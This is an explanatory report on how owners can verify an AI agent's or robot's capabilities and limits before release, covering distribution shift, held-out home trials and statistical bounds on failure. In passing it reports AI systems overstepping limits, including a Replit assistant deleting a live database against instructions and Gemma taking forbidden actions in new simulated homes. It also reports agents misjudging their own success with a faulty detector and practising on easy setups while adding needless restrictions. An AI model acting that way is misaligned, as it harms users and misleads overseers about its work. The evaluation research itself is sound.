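# Verifying what an AI agent can and cannot do in untested settings before it is released to customers

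## What does an owner need to know before an agent leaves the test room?

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A robot that vacuums floors is an agent, and so is a language model that reads a passenger's complaint, looks up the booking and issues a refund. The owner is the person or firm that is responsible for the agent and decides whether to release it, such as the robot's manufacturer or the airline that puts the refund agent on its website. When making that decision, the owner usually has results from a few settings it chose, but customers will use the agent in thousands of others.

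In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from 30 homes that were new to its robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that the robots completed 56% of their trials, which involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Any firm that sells such a robot still has to infer from those 30 homes how it will perform in its customers' homes.

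### The terms

A test room is any setting that the owner controls and uses to test the agent, such as a mock living room or a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) on which an airline might try out its refund agent. A customer setting is a place, system or stream of requests in which a customer will use the agent, such as a family's flat or the airline's live booking system.

The agent under test is the whole working system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft on how banks should document their agents, ties every claim to a particular deployment, defined by its model version, tools, permissions and accountable owner. An agent that can only read data in an isolated copy of a bank's systems poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

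A scenario is one concrete situation the agent must handle, with a setting, a starting state and a task. For the robot, it might be a particular kitchen, a chair lying across the doorway and an instruction to clean the floor. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a payment agent that can complete a standard transfer but must pause for approval when the amount exceeds its authority.

Scenarios differ in their features, which are describable properties of a setting that may affect the agent, such as the type of floor for a robot or a missing booking record for the refund agent. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts the features that matter to robot arms into 22 groups, according to what a change in the feature alters: the camera image, the wording of the instruction, the movement the task requires, or several of these.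 Different lighting alters only the image, while different surface friction alters the required movement but not the image, so the robot's cameras can't detect it. An owner who lists features from photographs of customers' homes will miss friction for the same reason.

A capability is a task that the agent can complete under stated conditions, such as vacuuming a furnished room with a hard floor or refunding a single ticket that the passenger bought by card. A limit is a condition under which the agent fails, or fails too often for its use. A rug deep enough to stall the wheels could be a limit for the robot, and a booking split between two airlines could be one for the refund agent. How often an agent can acceptably fail depends on its use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails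 unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, and still be unacceptable on its own.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of scenarios tested and the mix met in use. A firm may test its robot mostly in bare rooms and sell it for use in furnished ones. An airline may test its agent mostly on cancellations and find that passengers mostly want to change their flights. The same agent's success rate can differ greatly between the two mixes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists distribution shift, open-ended variety and errors that compound from step to step among the reasons why robots with impressive demonstrated capabilities can still be unreliable in everyday places.

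The operational design domain, a term from driverless cars, is the stated set of conditions in which the owner intends the agent to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition that covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and any road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. For example, a carmaker might specify dry motorways in daylight. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency applies the idea to any AI-based system, though a stated domain only approximates real conditions.

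Hsu and colleagues give a software example, an agent that sorts a bank's alerts about possible financial crime. Its domain is two kinds of retail alerts: those about customers who split a sum into small payments to escape reporting rules, and those about money that moves through accounts unusually fast. The bank makes no claim about a longer list of areas: sanctions evasion, terrorist financing, laundering through trade, complex shell companies and other jurisdictions.

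An owner can state the domain an agent is fit for without testing all of it. For example, an owner can declare a robot fit for all indoor floors after trying it on two, and customers can still take it outdoors.

### Five things to establish

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a playbook for managing AI risk, which it plans to update. In the playbook, NIST asks organisations to measure a system in conditions similar to those of its deployment, and to document the remaining differences and how far the results generalise. It also asks them to demonstrate that the system can fail safely when it has to operate beyond its knowledge. For the owner of an agent, these requests amount to five questions.

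1. What can the agent do? The answer is a list of capabilities, each with its conditions attached.
2. Under which conditions does it fail? The answer names features, so that the owner can redesign the agent, narrow the domain or warn the customer.
3. How often does it fail, and how badly? A robot that misses a corner and a robot that floods a kitchen have both failed.
4. Does it notice that it is failing, or about to fail, and does it stop safely? A refund agent that hands a strange case to a human clerk has done its job.
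5. Which conditions does the evidence not cover?

Answering the last question takes no further test runs, only a comparison of the tested conditions with the stated domain. It is easy to skip because nothing in a table of results prompts the owner to ask it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that most audits of algorithms examine general properties of a system and ignore the conditions in which it will operate. Hsu and colleagues want each agent's test record to list its gaps so that readers can see what remains unknown.

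### What an average success score leaves out

Most tests of software agents report only the average share of tasks completed. An owner can use that average as a fair first answer to what an agent can do, but not to answer the other four questions.

On the conditions of failure, take ten tasks with five runs of each, and two agents that each succeed in 40 of the 50 runs. Agent A completes eight of the tasks every time and never completes the other two. Agent B completes every task four times out of five. Both score 80%. The owner of A can study the two hopeless tasks, find out what they have in common and exclude it from the domain, whereas the owner of B has nothing to exclude. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call outcome consistency:

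C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. C equals 1 when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when each task succeeds in half its runs. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency. Success scores rose over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, which also includes robustness and the accuracy of the agent's own confidence, improved only slightly.

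The average success rate gives the agent's failure rate only for the owner's chosen mix of scenarios, and distribution shift can make the customers' rate quite different. The average also doesn't measure severity, because it counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as one failure each. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

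Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety measure out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise score well. Hsu and colleagues achieve a similar result with floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that the owner sets before testing. The alert-sorting agent fails if it attempts even one regulatory filing that it has no authority to make, whatever its average score.

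A success score also doesn't show whether an agent was less confident on the tasks it failed. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them. Its confidence is accurate on average, but the owner can't use it to decide which fifth of the work to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and recent models' ratings matched their average success more closely than older models' ratings did. On the general-assistant benchmark, however, recent models' ratings were no better at separating successes from failures, and those of some of the most recent models were worse.

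An agent's average test score does not show how it will perform in conditions the tests did not cover. *LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots, scores control models (the software that turns camera images into movements) separately on tasks from their training and on new ones. The model that did best on the new tasks completed 25.2% of them, compared with 80.2% of the familiar ones. Two other models ranked in opposite order on the two sets of tasks, so a buyer who compared them only on familiar tasks would have chosen the one that did worse on new tasks.

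### Two meanings of "unseen"

People use the word "unseen" for two quite different situations: a new combination of features that the owner has already tested, but never together, and a new feature that no test contained. Robot researchers sometimes test for the two separately. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) describes trials in which a robot is given familiar kinds of object in new pairings, such as a red cube to put on a yellow plate, and separates these trials from those outside the robot's domain.

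A model that handles each change in its input separately can still fail when the changes occur in a new combination. The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about photographs. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions and degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the text in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. That gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one image change with one text change. For two models of the Qwen family, between 26% and 29% of the questions that had survived each change on its own failed under at least one combination. In one case, a model still answered "black" when the photograph was slightly blurred or the question had mild character errors, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

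Testing only the harshest combinations still missed some failures. Among questions that also passed all 25 pairings of the strongest image change with the strongest text change, 11% to 14% failed on a milder combination. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them, so chance explains little of this. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combination tests on the surviving questions failed, so an average over tests would barely show them. These models only answer questions, so the rates may not hold for agents, but an agent that reads the same photographs and text would probably still have the problem to some degree.

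An owner cannot test every combination of features. Ten features with four possible values each produce a little over a million combinations (4¹⁰). Even Gao and colleagues, who ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots, built their list of features around one change at a time.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) compares two data sets by the combinations of t feature values that occur in each. It measures the share of combinations in the second set that are absent from the first. The share is 0 when the first set contains them all and 1 when it contains none. The paper compares training data with test data, but an owner can use the same measure to compare test-room data with a sample from customers.

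Suppose an airline has tested its refund agent on English requests about card payments, English requests about vouchers, and Spanish requests about card payments. Customers send all of these, plus Spanish requests about vouchers. With t = 1 the measure is 0, because the airline has tested both languages and both forms of payment. With t = 2 it is 0.25, because one of the four pairs of language and payment is new. If customers then also send Portuguese requests about card payments, the measure for t = 1 rises to 0.2, because one of the five values (three languages and two forms of payment) is new.

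The count leaves out any feature that nobody recorded, such as a missing booking record, because it appears on neither list. The measure can therefore be 0 while customers are sending requests that the agent cannot handle at all. Test-room data can show which combinations of known features are untried, but someone has to look at the customers' settings to find the features that nobody thought of.

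### A cleaning robot with 300 test runs

In an invented case, a firm has built a cleaning robot and run it 30 times in each of 10 test rooms. Eight rooms have hard floors and two have thick rugs.

| Floor | Test rooms | Runs | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | 8 | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Thick rug | 2 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Total | 10 | 300 | 264 | 88% |

None of the 300 runs caused serious damage, but the firm would need to calculate how low a risk of damage that result can support. It plans to send the robot to 5,000 homes. About 60% of them, or 3,000, have thick rugs, compared with 20% of the test rooms, so the firm would need to reweight the 88% figure before using it as a forecast. All ten test rooms were well lit, so the firm has no results for dim light.

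## How well do test results carry over to settings the agent has never seen?

The cleaning robot's maker has results from 300 runs in ten of its own rooms and needs to predict how the robot will perform in 5,000 homes. The most direct evidence on how far such results carry over comes from researchers who tested the same agent twice, first in a place they controlled and then outside it.

### From controlled areas to public places

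Between 2023 and 2025, a German panel of engineers, psychologists, safety experts and economists tested three service robots. One swept a pedestrian underpass, one picked up small litter in a park, and one recommended books in a library. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes six days of tests, with one day under controlled conditions and one in public for each robot.

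The sweeper was first tested in a closed-off part of the underpass at Ulm's main station, where it removed all 10 coffee spills and 9 of 10 pieces of paper. In the later test, with pedestrians passing, it picked up paper and broken glass and avoided every person, suitcase and bin, but it spread the coffee stains instead of removing them. It also covered slightly more floor per minute (14.5 square metres, up from 13.5), so an owner who tracked only speed would have thought it had improved.

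The panel first tested the litter robot on 56 square metres of synthetic lawn in Stuttgart. It missed seven items in each of two runs, mostly things such as rubber bands and cable ties rather than the cigarette ends and bottle caps it looks for. On a real lawn outside a Munich museum, it picked up 16 of the 23 items that the panel had laid out. It left litter near people because it steered around them, and it could not suck up bottle caps that had sunk into the grass. It then collected all 15 items on a patch of gravel with nobody in its way. Repeating the Stuttgart test would not have revealed the problem with sunken bottle caps, because the synthetic lawn lay on concrete and the caps could not sink in.

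The robot's log of the run on the Munich lawn listed 219 items. Most were litter that was already in the park, and some were rotten leaves that the software had misclassified as cigarette ends. Such a log gives an idea of the workload, but it doesn't include what the robot missed. To measure how much it missed, the panel had to lay out a known number of items.

A library robot scored 35.7% in a laboratory and 43.18% in Duisburg's public library on a weighted checklist for a conversation about books. Each score comes from a single conversation. In the public one, the robot often misunderstood the visitor, got stuck while processing, and never explained where in the library the book was. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the robot does better in public.

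The other two comparisons rest on almost as little data, with one run per place for the sweeper and two for the litter robot. They show that these failures happen but not how often. The teams also kept developing the robots and did not systematically record software versions, so a change in the robot may explain part of any difference.

The missing version records also weaken the panel's reason for testing safety only in the controlled phase, which was that the robots did not change afterwards. The standard test objects represent adults at work, so the panel made its own for the park: a five-year-old child, a hiking pole and a thin chrome pipe representing the leg of a charcoal grill. The litter robot's camera failed to detect the pipe. The certified safety system relied on a bumper, not the camera, but the result shows that a safety test in a hall covers only the hazards the testers think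 to include, even if the robot doesn't change afterwards.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A held-out setting is one that the owner keeps out of training and development and uses only for testing. The 30 homes that Figure rented in the San Francisco Bay Area were held-out settings for its Helix 2.5 model. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of video of the robot at work there. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) that the 56% success rate comes from 237 successes in 420 trials, an average of 14 trials per home.

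腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task, and that a trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure used one fixed version of the model throughout. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it to do all three tasks in other places.

Figure also tested a version with the same design and task training, but without the company's large collection of recorded human behaviour. That version succeeded in 9% of trials. The recordings contained little direct practice for the test, since no tested task made up more than 1.9% of them. Broad experience of how people move and handle things evidently helped the robot in unfamiliar homes.

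This comparison does not measure how much an unfamiliar home lowers the robot's success rate, because Figure would also have to test Helix 2.5 in homes where it had trained. The closest substitute is a comparison with the previous model, Helix 02, which needed training data from the site where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, had the same success rate across the 30 new homes as Helix 02 had at its single training site.

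Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, made a more direct comparison in 2025. It trained versions of its π0.5 model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places, kept the amount of data equal, and tested each version in mock homes that were not in the training data. The technical paper, *π0.5* (2025), reports results for four chores: clearing dishes into the sink, filling a drawer, tidying laundry away and making a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of places. The researchers also trained a version on data from the test homes themselves, to see how well the robot could do in familiar homes. The version trained on 104 places did about as well on average, even though the test homes were new to it.

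Training in a variety of places was not enough on its own. The full training also included data from other kinds of robot, web images and spoken coaching, and performance was much worse without these sources, even for a version that had trained in the test homes. The accompanying announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), reports a related test in which the robot had to move a named object into a drawer. With kinds of object absent from its robot training, the full model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 31% for a version trained without the data that stationary robots had collected in many other homes.

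π0.5's scores aren't directly comparable to Figure's 56%, because Physical Intelligence gave credit for each completed step. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Suppose a robot has a 96% chance of putting away each of 14 toys, independently of the others. With credit for each toy, it would score 96% on average, but it would clear the whole room, which is what a customer who wants a tidy room needs, only 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56).

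Physical Intelligence also ran π0.5 in three real homes, with ten trials per task, and found that its results in the mock homes had fairly represented its performance in the real ones. The robot still sometimes had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were hard to open, and spills that its own arm hid from the camera. The company's later model, π0.7, also handles multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unfamiliar surroundings.

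Success rates alone are a poor measure of progress in home robots. In 2024, researchers tested OK-Robot, a system they had built from existing vision and grasping models, in ten homes. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts to pick up one object and drop it somewhere else, and in 82% where the surroundings were tidy. Two years later, the company Figure reported almost the same overall rate, but for clearing a whole room or making a bed.

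### Success falls with distance from practice

An unfamiliar setting can differ from a familiar one slightly or in almost every respect. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in settings that differed to varying degrees from what they had practised. In most of the experiments, a language model writes a control program for a robot, runs it, looks at what went wrong and revises it. When the practice time runs out, the researchers freeze the program and test it.

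Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 practised on 40 simulated household tasks. Its programs succeeded in 94.4% of runs when the same tasks began from new starting positions. The same programs succeeded in 66.0% of runs when the researchers gave the robot a hidden hardware fault, such as worn gripper pads or a badly calibrated arm, and in 47.7% when they changed the wording, objects, layout or goal of the tasks.

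The 66.0% combines two very different results. Seven of the ten kinds of fault left the main camera in its place, and under those faults the programs succeeded 90% of the time, because they locate the object again before each movement. When the main camera had moved, they succeeded 9% of the time, because they assume the camera has not moved when they work out where things are, and they never check. A robot would hardly ever work after a customer knocked its camera, while most other faults would make little difference, but an owner who saw only the average would expect it to fail about a third of the time with any fault.

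Opus 5 also trained a version of π0.5 on successful runs of its own programs. The trained model still succeeded 69% of the time when the camera moved. Success fell as follows, averaged over the task groups for which Wang and colleagues had results for both designs.

| What the test changed | Control program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting positions | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| The scene, or a hardware fault | 59.7% | 55.3% |
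| The task, in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| The task and the simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

The control programs did better than the trained model on familiar tasks and in a new simulator, but worse on new tasks in the original simulator. The ranking of the two designs changed with the test, as the ranking of two models did in *LocoManiLab*. The last two rows may also overstate how well the agent handles new settings, because it had practised in the new scenes beforehand, though without knowing the tasks.

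#### When the agent sets its own practice

Wang and colleagues also used a real two-armed robot. The agent had to put the objects back itself after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row, or after 12 hours. An operator then set up ten scenes for each frozen program. Six practice runs ended with ten straight successes, but only one of those six programs succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded in just four each.

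The agents' own resets rarely produced difficult starting positions. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, 10 of the 64 starts in Opus 5's practice required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. In a spelling task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 never left a letter more than 0.48 metres from one of the robot's arms when it scrambled the letters. In two scenes, the operator left at least one letter farther away than that.

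Practice had also left the programs with unnecessary restrictions. Wang and colleagues examined all 116 test runs that failed or only partly succeeded, and found that none of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 of the runs, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen, typically after something had gone wrong once. Fable 5.1, for example, had limited the arm's reach to 0.49 metres, although the arm could reach 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted 15 degrees.

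An owner's staff can narrow a test in much the same way. Whoever puts the chairs back after each run of a cleaning robot decides which layouts the robot is tested on, and people tend to put chairs back where they were. A cheap remedy would be to have an operator from outside the development team arrange the chairs, with instructions to include awkward layouts.

Letting the agent judge its own success is even riskier. In one simulated run, Opus 5 built a success detector from sixteen early attempts. The detector later reported 699 successes, 91% of them false. Each reported success ended the attempt, so the robot often stopped without trying to grasp the object again. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without the faulty detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

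Some agents lose less in new scenes if they can keep looking while they work. On the real robot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% with frozen programs and 88.0% with live control, where it chose each command from what it could see. Fable 5.1 did no better with live control, scoring 66.4% compared with 70.2% for frozen programs, because it wrote scripts to do most of the work. The live tests used only five scenes per task, and a typical live attempt took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. An owner who tests an agent in one mode and sells it in the other, perhaps to save time or computing costs, should expect a different success rate.

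### The same tasks in ten more homes

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the home. HomeLoop is a simulator in which a language model controls a household robot and the home's cameras, sensors and appliances. Many of its 20 tasks begin with an ambiguous alert. When a smoke alarm sounds, for example, the agent should switch off the stove and call the emergency services if a pan is on fire, but leave the stove alone if a resident is just cooking.

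The researchers tested six models in a house they had designed by hand. They then ran one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, in ten more homes built from real floor plans. They used only the 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation had completed, so every task was possible. Gemma passed 73 of them, or 42.0%. If each task had gone as it did in the original house, Gemma would have passed 105, or 60.3%.

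A lucky run in the original house probably doesn't explain the drop, because Gemma passed 11 of the 20 tasks there in one run and 10 in another. Training in that house can't explain it either, because the researchers had not trained Gemma in any of the homes. The owner's choice of test room can therefore give misleading results even when the agent has had no chance to adapt to that room.

The kind of failure also changed. In 40 episodes in the original house, Gemma never took an action that the task forbade. It failed there by not acting, and especially by not calling the emergency services. In the new homes, it took forbidden actions in 15 episodes. In both of its original runs of the cooking task, it did not interfere with the resident, but it switched off the stove in seven of the eight new homes where the researchers tried that task. An owner who had studied only the first house would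 have prepared for Gemma failing to act, but not for it taking forbidden actions.

Results carried over better for some tasks than for others. Success fell from 70.6% to 47.1% on hazards such as fires and leaks, and from 66.7% to 40.0% on residents' requests, but it did not change on tasks involving the front door or a resident's fall. Poor lighting caused some of the trouble. In two homes the office was dark, and the detection software did not report a mug that the robot had to put away. Gemma ran the detector 31 times in one home before it switched on the light, and it never switched on the light in the other. The firm with the cleaning robot has tested only in well-lit rooms, so it could have a similar problem and not know it.

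#### Do the ten homes differ from one another?

Gemma's scores in the new homes ranged from 24% in home E to 53% in home C, which looks like a large difference.

| Home | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 15 | 19 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Tasks passed | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Chance alone could produce it, however. A chi-square test compares each home's result with what it would be if all the homes were equally hard:

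χ² = Σ (xₕ − nₕp)² / (nₕp(1 − p))

Here nₕ is the number of tasks run in home h, xₕ is the number passed, and p is the overall pass rate of 0.42. The actual sum is 5.7. If all ten homes were equally hard, the sum would average about 9 and would be at least 5.7 about three times in four.

The formula treats all tasks as equally hard, but they are not. For example, Gemma failed both chores wherever it tried them. Chance therefore causes less variation than the formula assumes. Even if it caused only half as much, the sum would double to about 11.5, and chance would still produce a sum that large about one time in four. This is weak evidence that the homes are alike, because with so few tasks in each home, chance can easily move a home's score by 12 percentage points. But an owner with these results would have no good reason to call home E difficult and start redesigning the robot around it.

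The drop from the original house is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 48 combinations of home and task whose outcome changed, 40 went from a pass to a failure. Several of the 48 come from the same task, and seven come from the cooking resident alone, so they are not independent evidence. This clustering is useful to the owner because it points to a situation that the agent handles badly in almost every new home, which is easier to act on than a list of homes with low scores.

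### Is varied training closing the gap?

The home-robot results are encouraging. Physical Intelligence trained on more places, Figure added recordings of human behaviour, and both saw better results in homes that were new to the robot. Other developers are also betting on more varied training data. *RDT2*'s summary for general readers says that most robots work well only in the settings and on the hardware they trained on. To change this, *RDT2* used more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held device in a wide range of places. If adding variety keeps improving results, owners might eventually be able to treat another ordinary home as familiar to the robot.

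The opposing view is that performance still drops too much and too unevenly in new settings for an owner to assume that test results will carry over. Figure's robot failed in 44% of its trials. Opus 5's programs kept working after most hardware faults but almost always failed after a camera moved. Gemma, a general-purpose model, still did worse when only the home changed.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Physical Intelligence measured how much a robot's average performance drops in a new home, and found that the drop can become small. Even then, the robot may fail often, because it may fail just as often in homes it knows. It may also fail completely in the few homes that have a particular feature. Varied training probably helps most with features that differ between training locations, such as layout and furniture, and less with changes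 to something that was the same in all of them. If every robot in the training data had its camera in the factory position, adding a hundred homes would not teach the model what to do when the camera has moved.

The choice of tests also biases the results in different directions. Figure and Physical Intelligence chose the homes and tasks for their own tests, and companies have reasons to choose ones that suit their robots. Wang and colleagues took many of their tests from benchmarks whose designers had changed the scenes to make them harder. Those changes are not a sample of what happens in customers' homes. The 47.7% therefore does not predict how any product will perform, but it does show that a score of 94.4% can leave many failures undetected.

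An owner cannot predict an agent's score in a new setting by subtracting a standard amount, such as ten percentage points, from its test-room score. The measured loss was close to zero for π0.5 in new mock homes, 18 points for Gemma in new simulated homes, and about 85 points for Opus 5's programs after a camera had moved. The loss depends on the agent's design and on which feature of the setting changes, so the owner has to measure it for its own agent.

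The firm with the cleaning robot therefore needs to find out whether any of its ten test rooms was truly held out. If its engineers adjusted the robot after watching it fail in those rooms, the 88% measures performance only in familiar places. The firm needs to test the robot in homes where its engineers have never worked, including some with thick rugs and some with dim light, and someone other than the engineers should arrange the furniture. The firm will usually learn more from a run in another home than from another run in the same room, because all the runs in one room share the same floor, furniture and light.

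## How many tests does a claim about failure need?

The cleaning robot's maker saw no serious damage in 300 runs. Even a robot that causes such damage once in every 500 runs would complete 300 runs without an incident more often than not. The firm needs to know the highest damage rate that is still plausible after 300 runs without serious damage.

### The most damage a clean record can hide

Let p be the chance of serious damage in one run, and assume for now that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run does not change the odds for another. The chance of n runs without damage is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The firm looks for the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

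(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs this gives 0.0099, or just under 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 firms running the same test would see no failures. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this robot is safe.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. When the number of runs, n, is more than about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs, the rule gives 3/300, or 1%.

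In 5,000 homes cleaned once a day, an incident rate of 1% would mean about 50 incidents a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. To rule out more than one incident a day, the firm would need about 15,000 runs without an incident.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula and uses it to plan small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug are expected to lose some hearing, and researchers want to know whether an added treatment protects them. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with treatment is below 31%, but ruling out a much smaller risk would take more patients.

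If some runs fail, the owner needs more runs to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for certifying automatic controllers, calculates how many runs it takes to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence.

| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
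| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

The shortest test rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 4% meets the requirement, but it would complete 45 runs without a failure only 16% of the time.

The owner also has to choose a row before testing. An agent that truly fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing a planned test of 45 runs. If the owner responds to a first failure by extending the test to 77 runs, that chance rises to 14.5%. If the owner allows a further extension to 105 runs after a second failure, it rises to nearly 18%.

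All these calculations assume that the owner notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long. If a robot loosens a washing machine's hose, it may cause a flood a week later, but a firm that inspects the room ten minutes after each run would record no damage.

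### Counting rooms instead of runs

The 1% bound relies on independent runs, but the firm did 30 runs in each room, with the same floor and furniture. If the robot causes damage only in homes with a certain kind of unstable lamp, 30 runs in a room without one provide no more evidence about that risk than a single run.

For a risk like this, the firm has 10 observations, not 300. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% of customers' homes. This means that up to about 1,300 of the 5,000 homes could contain something that regularly leads the robot to cause damage, and the firm could still plausibly have missed it in all ten rooms. Even this bound requires the ten rooms to be a random sample of customers' homes, which they are not, because the firm chose them. The firm would need to test 59 randomly chosen homes without damage to lower the bound to 5%, and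 299 to lower it to 1%.

Repeated runs in a room still have some use, because with only one run the firm could easily miss damage that is possible but uncommon there. Thirty runs without damage show, with 95% confidence, that the robot causes damage in fewer than 10% of runs in that room.

#### The design effect

Most risks depend partly on the room and partly on chance. Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which measures how much information repeated observations lose because they resemble one another:

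D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of runs per room is m. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients*, which deals with patients grouped by clinic, defines ρ as the variance between groups divided by the total variance. If ρ is 0, the room makes no difference and every run counts in full, but if ρ is 1, all runs in a room have the same result, so each room counts as only one run. The firm divides its total number of runs by D to find how many independent runs would give equally precise results.

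The robot's success rates show how large the effect can be. The robot succeeds in 88% of runs, so the total variance is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056. Its success rate is 7 percentage points above the average in rooms with hard floors and 28 points below it in rooms with thick rugs. If nothing else differs between rooms, the variance between them is 0.8 × 0.07² + 0.2 × 0.28² = 0.0196. That makes ρ about 0.186 and D about 6.4, so the 300 runs estimate the average success rate about as precisely as 47 independent runs would.

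The firm knows which rooms have rugs, so it can analyse the two floor types separately and weight the results by how common each type is among customers. It cannot do this for a feature nobody recorded. Using more rooms protects better against this problem, as the following comparison of two ways to divide 300 runs shows.

| ρ | Worth of 10 rooms × 30 runs | Worth of 100 rooms × 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
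| 0 | 300 independent runs | 300 independent runs |
| 0.05 | 122 | 273 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 150 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

New rooms cost money, so several runs per room can be better than one. If access to another room costs as much as c runs, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same room, then about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ) runs per room gives the most precise estimate for a given budget. With ρ = 0.2 and a room that costs as much as 25 runs, that is 10 runs per room.

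With only ten rooms, the firm cannot estimate ρ well, and standard corrections don't fully solve the problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, notes that the usual correction for clustering tends to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. It puts the real error rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups. *Position* (2025) warns more generally against using error bars based on the bell curve for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

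#### Tasks as rooms

For a software agent, runs are grouped by task rather than by room. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. They found ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests the ability to find and combine facts. Suppose the airline runs its refund agent five times on each of 50 test requests, and ρ is 0.6. The design effect is 3.4, so the 250 runs give about as much information as 74 independent runs.

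Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend more tasks rather than more repeats when the budget is fixed. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Their paper also gives a simpler formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent. The airline shouldn't use it with repeated tasks, because the error bars would be too narrow.

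### A lower bound on the success rate

The firm also wants to promise a minimum success rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, provides one without any assumption about how the scores are distributed, as long as they are independent and lie between two known limits, a and b:

true average ≥ observed average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

N is the number of scores and δ is the accepted chance of error. A run scores 0 or 1, so b − a = 1. With N = 300 and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 7 percentage points. The firm observed 88% success, so if the runs are independent, it can claim a success rate of at least about 81% with 95% confidence.

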